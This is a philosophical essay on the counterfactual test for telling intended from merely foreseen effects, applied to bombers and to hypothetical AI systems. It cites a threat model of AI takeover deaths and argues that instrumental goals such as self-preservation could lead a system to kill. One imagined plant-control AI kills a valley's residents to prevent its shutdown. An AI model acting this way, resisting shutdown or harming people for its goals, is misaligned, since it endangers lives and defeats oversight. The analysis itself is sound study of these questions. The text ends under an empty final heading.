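# The counterfactual test of intention and the sorting of AI harms into ends, means and by-products

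## Ends, means and by-products of a plan

The counterfactual test of intention is a way to decide whether an agent intended an effect of its action or merely foresaw it. To apply the test, we imagine that the action would not have had the effect, and consider whether the agent would then have lost something it was acting for. Philosophers have used the test mostly on human conduct, especially killing in war. More recently, computer scientists have built versions that work on a mathematical model of a machine's decision. These versions raise the newer question of whether such a test could show if an AI system that killed people, in a real or imagined case, was aiming at their deaths.

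Whether an agent intends an effect depends on which of three kinds it belongs to. An *end* is an effect the agent pursues for its own sake. A *means* is an effect the agent pursues because it helps bring about something else the agent wants. A *by-product* is an effect that plays no part in the agent's reasons for acting, even if the agent foresaw it as certain. Agents intend their ends and means but not their by-products.

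### The two bombers

The usual illustration is a pair of wartime pilots, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a standard version. The terror bomber sets out to kill civilians because their deaths will weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, such as a munitions factory, knowing that civilians nearby will die. Both pilots' end is victory. The terror bomber kills civilians as a means to it, while for the tactical bomber the deaths are a by-product. One can add a third pilot for whom the deaths are an end, because he hates the people of the city and wants them dead, whatever that does for the war.

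The terror bomber need not be surer of the deaths than the other bomber, or expect more of them. In the encyclopedia's version, the two raids will kill the same number of civilians, and this is equally certain in both cases. The philosopher Neil Roughley, in *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, goes further and makes the raids "behaviourally identical". Both pilots bomb a munitions depot next to a school, but one chose the depot to destroy the munitions and the other chose it to kill the children. The two men could expect exactly the same effects, so we cannot tell from what they foresee which effects each of them flew to bring about.

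Some moralists think the difference between a means and a by-product can determine whether a killing is murder. In *Mr. Truman's Degree*, Anscombe objected to Oxford's plan to honour President Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombings. She held that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder, whereas killing them is not necessarily murder when one only knows, as a matter of statistical certainty, that one's acts involve it. But she added that even this second kind of killing, such as a tactical bomber's, becomes murder if one is unscrupulous in considering the possibilities.

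An agent can foresee a by-product of a plan and accept it. Roughley describes a woman who drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that she risks an awful hangover. If she is minimally rational, she accepts the hangover as part of the package she has chosen, but she does not drink for the sake of it. The tactical bomber accepts the deaths in the same way. He may even count them heavily against the mission and fly only because destroying the factory matters more to him. The deaths are still a by-product, because they are no part of his reason for flying.

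Whether an effect is a means depends on the agent's plan, not on what happens later. Suppose, as Roughley does, that the enemy surrenders after the tactical bomber's raid, but only because of the children's deaths, which the pilot's plan did not rely on. The deaths caused the outcome he wanted, but they were not his means, because he did not bomb in order to bring them about.

An agent intends the means to an end as much as the end itself. Frances Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, imagines a government that destroys an ethnic group only because doing so will make it popular enough to win re-election. The government intends the destruction even though it does not want it for its own sake. Kamm also stresses that one act can have several intentions, so finding a military purpose for a bombing does not rule out a murderous one.

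### Intention, motive, wish and plans for later

"Intention" has several meanings in ordinary speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. Only the intention with which someone acts sorts effects into ends, means and by-products. Jeff Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, illustrates how it differs from an intention for the future. He intends to write a handout, and his intention in writing it is to clarify some points in a book. Likewise, a pilot who decides on Monday to fly on Friday has an intention for the future from Monday, even if he breaks a leg on Thursday and never takes off. The intention with which he acts is his purpose in what he does on the flight itself, such as dropping bombs.

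Intentional action is a looser notion than intention. The encyclopedia's entry on intention adapts a case of Anscombe's in which a man earns his pay by pumping water into the cistern of a house. He learns that the water is poisoned but keeps pumping. According to the entry, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires their deaths and only wants to do his job. In the terms used here, the deaths are a by-product, but his conduct can still be monstrous.

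Some legal usage is looser too. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that "direct intent" requires the agent to desire the outcome, while "indirect intent" covers the almost certain side effects of what the agent directly intends. The tactical bomber therefore indirectly intends the civilian deaths. The counterfactual test concerns direct intent, which is what "intention" means from here on.

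Motive is easy to confuse with intention because people use both to answer the question "Why did you do it?". Kamm points out that someone may intend to kill a person out of hatred, out of kindness if the person is suffering, or out of a desire to help others who need the organs. The intention to kill is the same in each case, and only the motive differs. Someone can also hate the people he kills without intending their deaths. In another of Kamm's cases, a man hates a whole group but this time sets out to kill only one member, and does not want the others to distract him. He foresees that some of them will die too. His hatred explains why he takes so little care to spare them, but he is not acting in order to kill them. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, calls motive "a wider notion". It includes revenge, which concerns something already done, and friendship, which gives an interpretation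 of the act without naming any future effect.

Regret does not turn a means into a by-product either. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life may be sorry about the disfigurement, and a terror bomber may be sorry about the dead, but the amputation and the killing are still means to their ends.

Wishing for an outcome is also different from intending it, since a person can want an outcome, and even cause it, without acting in order to produce it. Ward and colleagues retell a well-known case in which Louis wants and plans to kill his uncle. While driving to the uncle's house, he gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis caused the death he wanted, but he did not intend to cause it by running the man over, because he did not know who the pedestrian was and did not want to hit a pedestrian. An AI system could likewise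 cause a harm it values without having acted to produce it. Showing that a system values an outcome is therefore not enough to show that it took a particular action to produce it.

### The principle of double effect

Philosophers and theologians refined the distinction between means and by-products while working on the principle of double effect, which they commonly trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. Under this principle, a person may sometimes cause a grave harm as a foreseen by-product of pursuing a good end, even though causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. This is permissible only if the act is good or indifferent in itself, the good effect does not come about through the harm, and the good is great enough to compensate for the harm.

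One can accept the distinction and reject the principle. Roughley grants that the two bombers differ in attitude but denies that this difference makes one raid permissible and the other not. Kamm argues that even a genocidal intention does not make an act impermissible when other facts justify the act. Sorting AI harms requires only the distinction, so it does not depend on whether a by-product is easier to excuse.

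The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. The entry illustrates this bias with someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one workman, either to save five people or to save a rare wildflower. Anyone who thinks the death was a side effect in the first case but intended in the second has let a moral verdict shape the description. People would strongly disapprove of an AI system killing large numbers of people, so without an explicit test, their judgments about what the system intended are likely to be biased in the same way.

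### Why people sort imagined AI harms, and three systems to sort

Writers on AI risk divide possible catastrophes along similar lines, partly because different kinds of harm call for different remedies. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research presents as speculative, considers how many people would die if AI systems seriously at odds with their developers' intentions seized power. It lists three main causes of death. The systems might kill many people because doing so helps them take or keep power. Their industrial expansion might kill people as a by-product, for instance by boiling the oceans. Finally, they might want people dead, which the notes treat as unlikely but not negligible.

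Whether deaths are ends, means or by-products affects the forecast. Keeping people alive through the industrial expansion would probably take well under a billionth of the resources the systems would eventually command, so a very slight concern for human survival could be enough to prevent most deaths from the expansion. That concern would probably do little to prevent killing that helped the systems take over, or killing they wanted for its own sake.

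The division also bears on which goals are dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that almost any goal could lead to catastrophe through instrumental goals (means, in the present terminology), which an agent pursues only to achieve something else. A system trying to preserve itself or acquire resources could kill people because they are in its way, even if it does not value killing, so developers need to do more than keep malevolent goals out.

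Some classifications use the word "intent" to divide harms by foresight. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them partly by whether they were intentional. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines a risk as intentional if it is due to an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if the outcome was unexpected. This definition classes the harm from both bombers as intentional. The AI Incident Database applies the same variable to recorded incidents and lists 416 as intentional, 560 as unintentional and 12 as other. These figures do not separate the 416 into incidents where harm was an end, a means or a foreseen by-product.

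Three hypothetical AI systems show how the categories differ. Each runs a chemical plant above a valley and opens the same valve, releasing a gas that it correctly predicts will kill everyone living below.

- The *end system* values human deaths. It opens the valve because the gas will kill, and it has no other use for the release.
- The *means system* values only the output of the works. The people in the valley are about to shut the works down, and it opens the valve to kill them before they can. Releasing the gas does nothing else for production.
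- The *by-product system* also values only output. Releasing the gas lets the works run faster, and the people in the valley can neither help nor hinder it. Their deaths do nothing for its goal.

The three differ in the same way the pilots do. An investigator who knew only the valve's position, the number of dead and the system's prediction could not tell which of the three had been in charge.

### What "intention" means when the agent is a machine

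Saying that the means system intends the deaths is a claim about which effects explain its choice. It opened the valve rather than leaving it shut because of what the deaths would do for production. The claim does not imply that the system feels anything or is conscious of a purpose. People already describe chess programs this way without assuming that they have an inner life. If a program gives up a knight to draw the opposing king into the open, and this leaves the program with a weak pawn, the exposed king is a means to checkmate and the weak pawn is a by-product.

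Ward and colleagues adopt this sense when they tie a machine's intention to its reasons for choosing a decision. They concede that ascribing intent to AI systems is contentious and that many researchers avoid the word. They quote one group that wrote that a system acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive", and they find the meaning of this phrase unclear. They prefer to define intention precisely enough to check it against behaviour.

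Philosophers can analyse intention without describing psychological processes or conscious experience. Anscombe held that setting out someone's practical reasoning is meant to describe an order in which one thing is done for the sake of another, which is different from reporting what goes on psychologically. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) draws on Michael Bratman, who analysed intentions as parts of plans that organise action and guide deliberation, and observes that this analysis makes no immediate appeal to conscious experience. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also sets aside consciousness and free will, on the ground that much of the theory of intention applies to any planning agent with goals and limited resources.

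*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats talk of a system's intentions as a pragmatic strategy of explanation, one that supports at most an "as-if" notion of agency and falls short of the kind of intentionality that free will would require. Blaming or punishing a machine would require more than this notion, but it is enough for sorting harms, and claims about intention can still be false under it. If the by-product system would have opened the valve even if the valley had been empty, it did not intend the deaths, whatever one thinks about machine minds. Ward and colleagues think the notion is more appropriate the more closely a system's behaviour resembles that of a rational agent choosing what best serves its goals, and existing AI systems resemble such an agent to very different degrees.

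## The test and its different wordings

To apply the counterfactual test to the two bombers, we ask what would have been different if each had believed that his raid would kill no civilians. Philosophers finish this question in different ways, and three versions matter most:

- Would the agent still have acted?
- Would the action have failed, at least in part?
- Would the agent have had some reason not to act, or to switch to another act?

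All three wordings classify the two bombers correctly. A terror bomber who expected no deaths would expect no loss of morale, so he would not fly. If he flew and nobody died, his raid would have failed, and learning this beforehand would have given him a reason not to fly. The tactical bomber would fly anyway. His raid would succeed if it destroyed the factory, and learning that nobody would die would give him no reason to stay home. The three answers can differ when an agent has more than one purpose or welcomes an effect he is not aiming at.

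### Early versions

In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), the legal philosopher Antony Duff quotes a definition from the eighteenth-century philosopher and jurist Jeremy Bentham. For Bentham, a person directly intends a consequence when the prospect of producing it was one of the links in the chain of causes that led him to act. This definition suggests a test, which is to ask whether the other links would still have led him to act without that one.

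Anscombe came closer in 1957. She held that someone does P in order that Q only if he accepts that he could not have that intention while admitting "But if P, Q won't happen." Suppose someone tells the man pumping water in her example that a pipe has burst and the water will never reach the cistern. If he agrees and keeps pumping for the exercise, he is not pumping in order to fill the cistern. Duff also cites Anthony Kenny, but for the distinction between intended and foreseen effects rather than for a test.

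Anscombe's remark is about what a person can consistently think while acting. Later writers asked what that person would have done or felt if things had turned out differently. *It's Not the Thought that Counts* (Markoč 2016) sorts their versions into three. John Searle, Alan Donagan and Suzanne Uniacke ask whether the agent's plan would have been thwarted. Charles Fried, Jonathan Bennett and, in earlier work, Kamm ask whether the agent would have tried something else to bring about the effect. Bennett and Lawrence Masek ask whether the agent would have been disappointed, or at least not glad.

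One of Duff's examples shows that disappointment is a poor guide to intention. He imagines giving a fair grade to an essay by Pat, a student who has annoyed him all term. He knows the grade will hurt her, and wants it to, but he gives it because the essay deserves it. If Pat took the grade cheerfully, he might well be disappointed, but he would still have done what he set out to do. Hurting her was therefore only a welcome by-product. Markoč can accept this because he thinks a "yes" to the test is necessary but not sufficient for intention.

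### Would the agent still have acted?

This is the simplest version, and Duff starts from something close to it. On his first account, an agent acts because he wants a certain result if two conditions hold. First, he would not have acted as he did unless he had wanted that result and believed his action might produce it. Second, if he had believed some other action would achieve it much more efficiently, he would have done that instead.

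Duff immediately raises a problem. A man sets out to return a lost wallet to get a reward. He then learns that there is no reward, but he returns the wallet anyway because he thinks returning people's property is reason enough. He would have acted without the reward, yet he was acting to get it. Duff replies that this describes the man's intention too simply. The man wanted to get the reward *or* to return lost property, and he would not have acted if he had expected to do neither.

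This reply saves Duff's account of acting for a reason, but it makes the question less useful for sorting harms. If a bomber would fly either to destroy a factory or to kill the people around it, we can say that he would have stayed at home had he expected neither result, but that does not tell us whether the deaths were among his purposes on this raid.

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a bomber values the destruction of a factory at 10 and the deaths of nearby civilians at 3, because he thinks they will weaken the enemy's morale. He counts the fuel and danger as 4 against the raid. If he expects both effects, the raid is worth 9 to him. If he expects the factory to be destroyed and nobody to die, it is still worth 6, so he flies. The deaths were part of his reason for flying, but he would have flown without them.

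Kamm makes the same point without numbers. An agent may lose one reason for an act and still go ahead because other reasons support it. So even if he would have acted without the harm, he may still have intended it when he expected it. The more good reasons he has for the act, the less we learn about his intentions from finding out that he would have done it anyway.

An agent's refusal to go ahead is better evidence, but it is not conclusive either. Someone may refuse to act unless a certain effect will follow, even though he is not acting to bring it about. *The Loop Case and Kamm’s Doctrine of Triple Effect* (2008) reports that Kamm herself once called the test inadequate for this reason.

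### Would the action have failed?

Duff's solution is the test of failure. We suppose that the action does not produce an effect the agent expected, and ask whether he would regard the action as a failure. If so, he intended to produce that effect. If the effect makes no difference to whether the action succeeded, it was only a by-product.

Duff applies this test to Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to help his friends escape. The explosion killed twelve people living nearby, and a court convicted him of murder. Duff argues that Barrett did not intend the deaths, even if he was certain that people would die. He wanted a hole in the wall, and his action would not have failed if the bomb had made one without killing anybody. Duff still holds him fully responsible for the deaths, and says that Barrett killed his victims intentionally in the looser sense of the word.

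The test can also separate several effects of one action. In another of Duff's legal cases, Mrs Hyam set fire to Mrs Booth's house to frighten her into leaving town. On his reading, the plan would have failed if the house had not caught fire, if the fire had put nobody in danger, or if Mrs Booth had not been frightened. It would not have failed if everyone had escaped unhurt. Mrs Hyam therefore intended the fire, the danger and the fear, but not death or injury, although she foresaw these were likely.

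Duff also discusses a man who boards a plane to Manchester, a city he dislikes, because he is desperate to leave London. If he takes the first plane available, whatever its destination, then landing at Luton instead would not make his action a failure, so he does not intend to go to Manchester. If he chooses the plane because Manchester offers his best escape route, he does intend to go there, as a means.

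Duff counts partial as well as complete failure, which makes the test better than asking whether the agent would still have acted. The bomber who wants both to destroy the factory and to cause the deaths would still fly if he expected no deaths. But if he flew expecting both and nobody died, he would have partly failed. The man who returns the wallet and gets no reward also partly fails, provided he wanted both the reward and the satisfaction of returning the wallet. If either would have contented him completely, going without the reward would not be a failure.

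In this version, we need to know what the agent was trying to do before we can say whether he failed, because an agent's intentions determine what counts as success, as Duff himself says. The test explains well what it is to intend an effect, but it does not give an investigator a way to find out whether an agent intended one. Two outsiders who disagreed about whether Barrett wanted to kill the neighbours would also disagree about whether a bomb that killed nobody would have been a complete success.

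### Would the agent have had a reason to hold back or switch?

Kamm's 2025 wording is in terms of reasons. Suppose that, contrary to fact, an act would not cause a particular outcome. If that would give the agent at least some reason not to do the act, or to change to an act that did lead to the outcome, then he intended the outcome. Otherwise he merely foresaw it, even if he was certain of it.

Her basic example goes as follows:

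1. A state is about to bomb enemy combatants, and its planners expect the raid to harm some civilians too.
2. The planners find out that this raid will not harm any civilians after all.
3. We ask whether this discovery gives them a reason not to bomb.
4. We also ask whether it gives them a reason to bomb another target, which is just as useful militarily but where the bombs would harm civilians.

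If either answer is yes, the planners intended to harm civilians. If the discovery makes no difference to their reasons, they only foresaw the harm.

A bomber's choice between targets can reveal a purpose that his decision to fly does not. The bomber with two purposes valued destroying the factory at 10 and the deaths at 3, and he counted the raid itself as a loss of 4. Once he learns that nobody will die at the first factory, that raid is worth 6 to him. A second factory is equally important and equally dangerous to attack, but people live around it, so bombing it is worth 9 and he switches targets. The military gain and the loss from flying the raid are the same for both factories, so only the deaths can explain his preference. A tactical bomber who counted the deaths as a loss of 2 would value the first raid at 6 and the second at 4, so he would stay with the first.

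The switch also matters because losing a reason for an act is different from gaining a reason against it. When the man with the wallet hears that there is no reward, he has less reason to return it, but perhaps no reason not to. Suppose instead that he could, with equal effort, either leave the wallet at a police station for nothing or take it to the owner for a reward. If he was after the reward, he has a reason to go to the owner. We could miss this reason if we asked only whether he had a reason *not* to return the wallet.

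Kamm's wording gives the right answer about Pat only if "some reason" covers just the reasons the agent would give some weight in deciding, and not wishes he sets aside. Duff wanted Pat to be hurt, so one could say he would have had a reason to grade her more harshly if the fair grade was not going to hurt her. But he did not give her the fair grade in order to hurt her, and he would not have let that wish influence him. Duff distinguishes having a reason from acting for it, and adds that a person may reject a wicked desire as giving him no reason at all.

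### Patterns of choice and records of deliberation

An investigator can rarely see an agent's reasons directly. Kamm, who is concerned with proving genocide when a state's attacks also served a military aim, proposes two kinds of evidence for those reasons. The first is a series of decisions. Suppose a state repeatedly passed over operations that were unlikely to help destroy an ethnic group, and chose others that were likely to do so and were no more effective militarily. This would show that the state intended to destroy the group.

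A single decision of this kind would prove much less. Duff notes that people often choose between equally good options for no particular reason, as when someone picks one of two equally quick routes home. A tactical planner who did not care about civilians might bomb the populated target simply because it came first on the list. If he chose the populated target ten times out of ten, chance would be a poor explanation. The inference also depends on whether the planner thought the options equally effective. If he believed, even wrongly, that the populated targets were more important, the pattern has an explanation that does not involve aiming at civilians.

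The other kind of evidence is a record of how the agent reached a decision. Kamm imagines a meeting where someone objects to an operation because it has little chance of destroying the ethnic group. Others give weightier reasons for going ahead, and point out that there is still some chance of destroying the group. The operation goes ahead, and the group is destroyed. The choice alone would not reveal the purpose, since the other reasons were enough to support it, but the minutes would. A language model's written reasoning might be a similar record, if it reflects how the model actually reached its decision.

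Kamm allows that the planners in this example intended the destruction even though they thought it unlikely. Duff agrees that an agent can intend a result without expecting to achieve it. Someone who fires at a distant target, thinking he will probably miss, still fires in order to hit it. He only needs to believe that he has some chance.

Kamm also treats attacks as evidence of intent if they helped destroy the group and had no military purpose. But another of her examples shows that ruling out a legitimate reason for a harmful act does not establish that the harm was the reason. In this example, a state bombs targets knowing that this will not help it militarily and will destroy part of an ethnic group. The bombing is meant to prolong the war and so keep the country's leader in power. This other wrongful purpose makes it harder to show that the state was also aiming at the group.

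### What must stay the same

In all three versions, we imagine a situation in which the effect is missing, and the answer depends on what else we change. The agent's values must stay the same. A tactical bomber who no longer cared about winning the war would not fly, but we could not infer from this why the actual bomber did. Kamm also holds the probability of the outcome constant.

Beliefs are harder to handle because some of them have to change. We must remove the agent's belief that the act will cause the harm, and also his beliefs about what the harm would cause. If we removed only the first, a terror bomber would expect no deaths but still expect the raid to break the enemy's morale. He would still fly, and we would wrongly conclude that he had not intended to kill.

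We must not, however, change the agent's beliefs about what comes before the harm or happens alongside it. A tactical bomber may be convinced that no bomb could destroy a factory without killing people nearby. If we tell him only that nobody will die, he may infer that the bombs will miss or fail to explode, and call off the raid. It would then look as though he had intended the deaths. Markoč avoids this mistake by assuming that the agent in the imagined situation knows all the relevant facts, including that the factory will be destroyed. His example is a bomber who cannot see the factory through thick cloud and treats civilian deaths as a sign that he has hit it. Seeing the civilians alive would disappoint him only because it would suggest that he had not hit the factory.

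For example, the proper change in the three chemical plant cases is that everyone in the valley has a gas mask and the system in charge knows this, while everything else stays the same.

- The end system no longer gets anything from opening the valve.
- The means system gets nothing either, because the people will survive and shut the works down.
- The by-product system still gets faster production, so it has the same reason as before to release the gas.

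If we had instead removed the deaths by supposing the valve was jammed, the by-product system would also have lost its faster production, and we would have wrongly concluded that it was aiming at the deaths.

### Telling ends from means

If the people in the valley had gas masks, the end system and the means system would both lose their reason to open the valve. The counterfactual test therefore separates what an agent intends from what it merely foresees, but it does not separate ends from means. It also gives the same answer for the terror bomber and the pilot who hates the city's people.

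To tell these apart, we need a second question: if the agent could have its further goal without the harm, would it still want the harm? Suppose the enemy surrenders just before take-off. The terror bomber no longer needs the deaths, so they were a means. The pilot who hates the city still wants them, so for him they were an end. Likewise, if the people in the valley gave up their plan to shut down the works, the means system would leave the valve closed, while the end system would open it.

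Confusing the two questions has led to an objection to the test. Markoč reports that many philosophers, Bennett among them, think the test fails for harms intended as a means. They imagine that the terror bomber's raid breaks the enemy's morale and ends the war, but by a miracle no civilian dies. The bomber has what he wanted and is glad the civilians survived. According to the critics, the test implies that he never intended to kill them, which is absurd.

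Markoč replies that the critics have misdescribed the bomber. If he intended to kill civilians as a means of winning, his intention is satisfied only if they die, and he would not be glad to see them alive. If he is glad, he intended only to bomb them, or to use them in some way that need not harm them. Markoč admits that this reply makes the controversial assumption that anyone who intends an effect is attracted to it apart from its usefulness. The assumption seems too strong, because a bomber who wants the deaths only to help win the war has no such attraction, and his is the intention we are trying to describe.

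Duff has a better answer, which is that we must apply the test in the light of what the agent believed when he acted. In his example, a swindler writes to Pat pretending to be a poor widow in desperate need. Pat sees through the letter but generously sends money anyway. On Duff's view, the swindler still intended to deceive her, even though he got the money without doing so. When he posted the letter, he thought that he would get no money unless Pat believed it, so he would have regarded a failure to deceive her as a failure of his plan. Had he seriously relied on her generosity as a second possibility, he would have intended to get the money either by deceiving her or by moving her to pity.

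The terror bomber is in the same position as the swindler. He believed that morale would not break unless civilians died, so he would have expected a raid without deaths to fail. The critics imagine a miracle in which morale breaks for some other reason, which amounts to asking whether he would want the deaths if he could win without them. He would not, which shows that the deaths were a means rather than an end, but does not show that they were a by-product.

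The second question is useful only once we know that the agent intended the harm. When Duff graded Pat's essay, he would still have wanted her to be hurt even if he could have given the grade without hurting her. If we asked the second question first, we would mistake her hurt feelings for an end of his action, though he was not acting to hurt her.

A harm can be both an end and a means. A pilot might hate the people of a city and also believe that their deaths will help win the war. If the enemy surrendered first, he would still want the city's people dead, so their deaths were an end. To find out whether their deaths were also a means, we have to deliberately change one of his values. We imagine that he no longer hates them and ask whether their deaths would still give him a reason to fly.

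## Where the test gives the wrong answer

The counterfactual test can count a harm as intended when the agent was only relying on it. It can also miss a harm the agent aimed at, because he had another purpose or another way to succeed.

### Relying on a harm

Kamm defends the test but gives a case in which she thinks it fails:

1. Bombing a military facility will destroy it and will also kill civilians.
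2. The community will be grieving for the dead, so it will not rebuild the facility quickly.
3. If the community did rebuild it quickly, there would be no point in bombing it.
4. So if the planners learned that no civilians would die, they would call off the raid.

The planners would have a reason not to bomb if nobody was going to die, so the deaths count as intended under Kamm's own wording. They also count as intended under the other two wordings, because the planners would not have acted without the deaths, and a raid that killed nobody would have gained them nothing lasting.

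Kamm thinks this conclusion is wrong. In her view, the planners bomb *because* the civilians will die, but not *in order to* kill them. The deaths are a condition of acting, meaning that the planners would not bomb without them. She compares this with someone who decides to go on living because she will not be in pain. She would not go on if she were in pain, but she does not live in order to avoid pain.

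A condition of acting is not quite a by-product either, because whether the raid takes place depends partly on these deaths. If Kamm is right, some harms are not ends, means or by-products.

### The doctrine of triple effect

Kamm had already used the rebuilding case in a 2000 paper on what she calls the doctrine of triple effect. As *The Loop Case and Kamm’s Doctrine of Triple Effect* explains, her doctrine adds a third kind of effect to the intended and the merely foreseen, one that the agent acts because of but need not intend.

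She illustrates it with a party. The hosts want to have fun, but they know the party will leave a big mess, and they would not give it if they had to clean up alone. In Markoč's retelling, they expect their friends to feel indebted and help. Without that feeling there would be no party, but nobody would say the hosts are giving it to make their friends feel indebted.

Kamm uses the distinction to explain a puzzle about runaway trolleys. In the usual case, a bystander saves five people by diverting a trolley onto a side track, where it kills one man. In the Loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, and only the man's body stops the trolley from reaching them. Judith Jarvis Thomson asked what difference the extra track could make. She thought diverting the trolley was still permissible, and concluded that we should give up the principle of double effect. Kamm replies that a bystander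 who diverts the trolley because it will hit the man need not be diverting it in order to hit him.

This conflicts with the common assumption that a rational agent who intends an end, and believes that something is a necessary means to it, must also intend that means. Kamm rejects this assumption in her 2000 paper, whose title includes the words "a rational agent need not intend the means to his end".

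### One more easy step

Kamm adds a second test to separate "because of" from "in order to". Suppose the planners have bombed the facility and then discover that the civilians survived. They could still ensure the civilians' deaths with a further act that is easy, risk-free and undetectable but not needed to destroy the facility. Kamm argues that planners who intended the deaths would take this step, so planners who would not take it did not intend the deaths, even though they would not have bombed without expecting them.

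The extra step has to be easy and safe because people often pass up a surer way of getting what they intend. In one of Duff's examples, a killer shoots from 200 yards. He would be more likely to hit his victim from closer range, but also more likely to get caught. He is not doing everything he could to ensure the death, but he certainly intends it.

Kamm's conditions remove the practical reasons for refusing the step, but not the moral or emotional ones. A terror bomber might be willing to kill people from the air but unable to bring himself to poison the survivors, even if nobody would find out. He would refuse the extra step even though he dropped his bombs in order to kill. Markoč points out that an intention can be conditional on particular means. Someone might intend to go for a run only if his favourite trainers are clean, and the terror bomber may likewise have intended to kill, but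 only by bombing. Refusing the step is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that an agent did not intend the deaths.

Willingness to take the step proves even less, because people may take easy steps to secure a condition of acting without that condition being the purpose of the original act. The woman who goes on living because she is not in pain would presumably take a safe, free painkiller if pain came, and the hosts might drop a hint if their guests forgot to help. Similarly, planners who had only relied on the deaths might decide to kill the survivors once they saw that the raid would otherwise be wasted. They would then have a new intention, which they need not have had when they bombed.

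The extra step is especially hard to interpret when the agent is a machine that does whatever best serves its goal. Suppose a fourth system runs the chemical plant. Releasing the gas would make production faster, but any survivors would close the valve within the hour, so opening it is worthwhile only if everyone in the valley dies. The system opens the valve and then finds that they all have gas masks. If it values only output and can kill them another way without reducing output, it will. It would refuse only if something in its values or rules counted against killing. Its choice therefore shows whether it has such a value or rule, but not whether it opened the valve in order to kill.

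### Do the planners use the deaths?

One can reply to Kamm that the planners do use the deaths. They want the facility out of action for a long time, and the bombs alone would not achieve that without the civilians' deaths. Duff says we intend the means to an end because we think we will achieve the end only through those means, and the planners think this about the deaths. Anscombe, in a passage Markoč quotes, calls it nonsense to pretend that one does not intend the means one takes to one's end.

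Kamm answers that the deaths help to sustain the military success but do not produce it, since the planners have already produced it by destroying the facility. But by her own account the destruction would be pointless if it did not last. The planners want a long interruption, and the deaths help to produce that. The distinction between producing and sustaining would also excuse too much. The means system kills the people in the valley to stop them shutting down the works, so one could say that their deaths merely sustain production that is already under way. Yet the deaths are still the system's means, because it has no other reason to open the valve.

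The party also differs from the bombing. The friends' help adds nothing to the fun and only removes a burden that would have outweighed it, whereas the civilians' deaths contribute to what the planners want. We can therefore agree that the friends' sense of debt is only a condition of giving the party, and still say that the deaths are a means.

Markoč agrees with Kamm that people can intend an end without intending a means necessary to it. He imagines a chemotherapy that can kill cancer cells only by damaging the patient's organs, and thinks the doctor need not intend the damage. He admits that not everyone will share this intuition. The intuition may come partly from real chemotherapy, where damage to healthy organs is a side effect. If the damage itself cured the patient, the treatment would be more like an amputation, and it is hard to deny that a surgeon who amputates a leg intends to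 remove it.

How we should classify the deaths may depend on how the planners designed the raid, which Kamm's description leaves out. If they designed it only to destroy the facility, and treated the expected deaths as a background fact that made the raid worth carrying out, her description fits. But if they chose the hour or the weapon so that enough people would die to cause the grief, the deaths were a means.

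This uncertainty weakens the evidence Kamm proposes for proving genocide. She would look for a series of decisions in which a state chose operations likely to destroy an ethnic group over others that were at least as effective militarily. Planners who relied on grief would also keep preferring populated targets. They could say that these targets are more effective because grieving survivors are slow to rebuild, but a terror bomber could say the same of killing civilians, because it breaks morale. To catch the terror bomber, we have to compare the targets' military effectiveness without counting what the deaths contribute. That comparison would also catch the planners who relied on grief, for whom, on Kamm's view, the deaths are only a condition.

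A condition of acting can also make a murderous plan look partly defensive. Kamm imagines soldiers who set off a bomb solely to eliminate a large part of an ethnic group. The bomb also kills enemy combatants, whose deaths are necessary to defend the soldiers' country. Kamm allows that the soldiers may want these deaths as cover, because they would certainly be punished without it. If so, they would have a reason not to set off a bomb that killed no combatants. Under the test, the combatants' deaths then count as intended, and an investigator might conclude that the soldiers were trying to defend their country, although they regard its defence as a side effect.

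### Two purposes, either of them enough

The opposite mistake is to miss a harm that the agent intended. Suppose a bomber thinks that either destroying a factory or killing the people around it would be enough to justify a raid, and he expects to do both. He would still fly to destroy the factory if nobody was going to die, or to kill the people if the factory was going to survive. Anyone who asked only whether he would still have acted without each result would have to conclude that he intended neither, and so that he flew for no purpose.

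The problem arises only when each purpose is enough by itself. Duff describes taking a train to London partly to get there and partly because he enjoys train journeys. He would fly if he did not want the train journey, and he would stay at home if he did not want to be in London. Taking away either purpose changes what he does, so the simplest wording of the test correctly identifies both.

If the bomber wants both results, the other two wordings still correctly classify the deaths as intended. But if either result alone would fully satisfy him, a bombing without deaths would not be a failure and would give him no reason to switch. All three wordings then wrongly classify the deaths as unintended.

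A better test takes away both the destruction of the factory and the deaths, then restores only the deaths. With neither in prospect, the bomber stays at home. If restoring the deaths is enough to make him fly, he would bomb for the sake of the deaths alone. Computational versions of the test apply this idea to sets of effects rather than single ones. But the test still shows only what would have been enough to move him. A pilot might hate the people below enough to bomb them for that reason alone, yet on this occasion put his hatred aside and fly only because he has orders to destroy the factory.

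These cases raise problems for Duff's four conditions for bringing about a result intentionally: the agent wants the result, believes that his action might produce it, acts because of that want and belief, and does in fact cause it. A. P. Simester, in *Paradigm intention* (1992), calls Duff's analysis instructive but argues that the conditions need extensive modification to avoid a number of difficulties. The bomber with two sufficient purposes raises a problem for the word "because" in the third condition. He would still have acted if he had had only one of his two wants, so he meets the condition only if we combine them into a single want, as Duff did for the man with the wallet.

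### A second way to succeed

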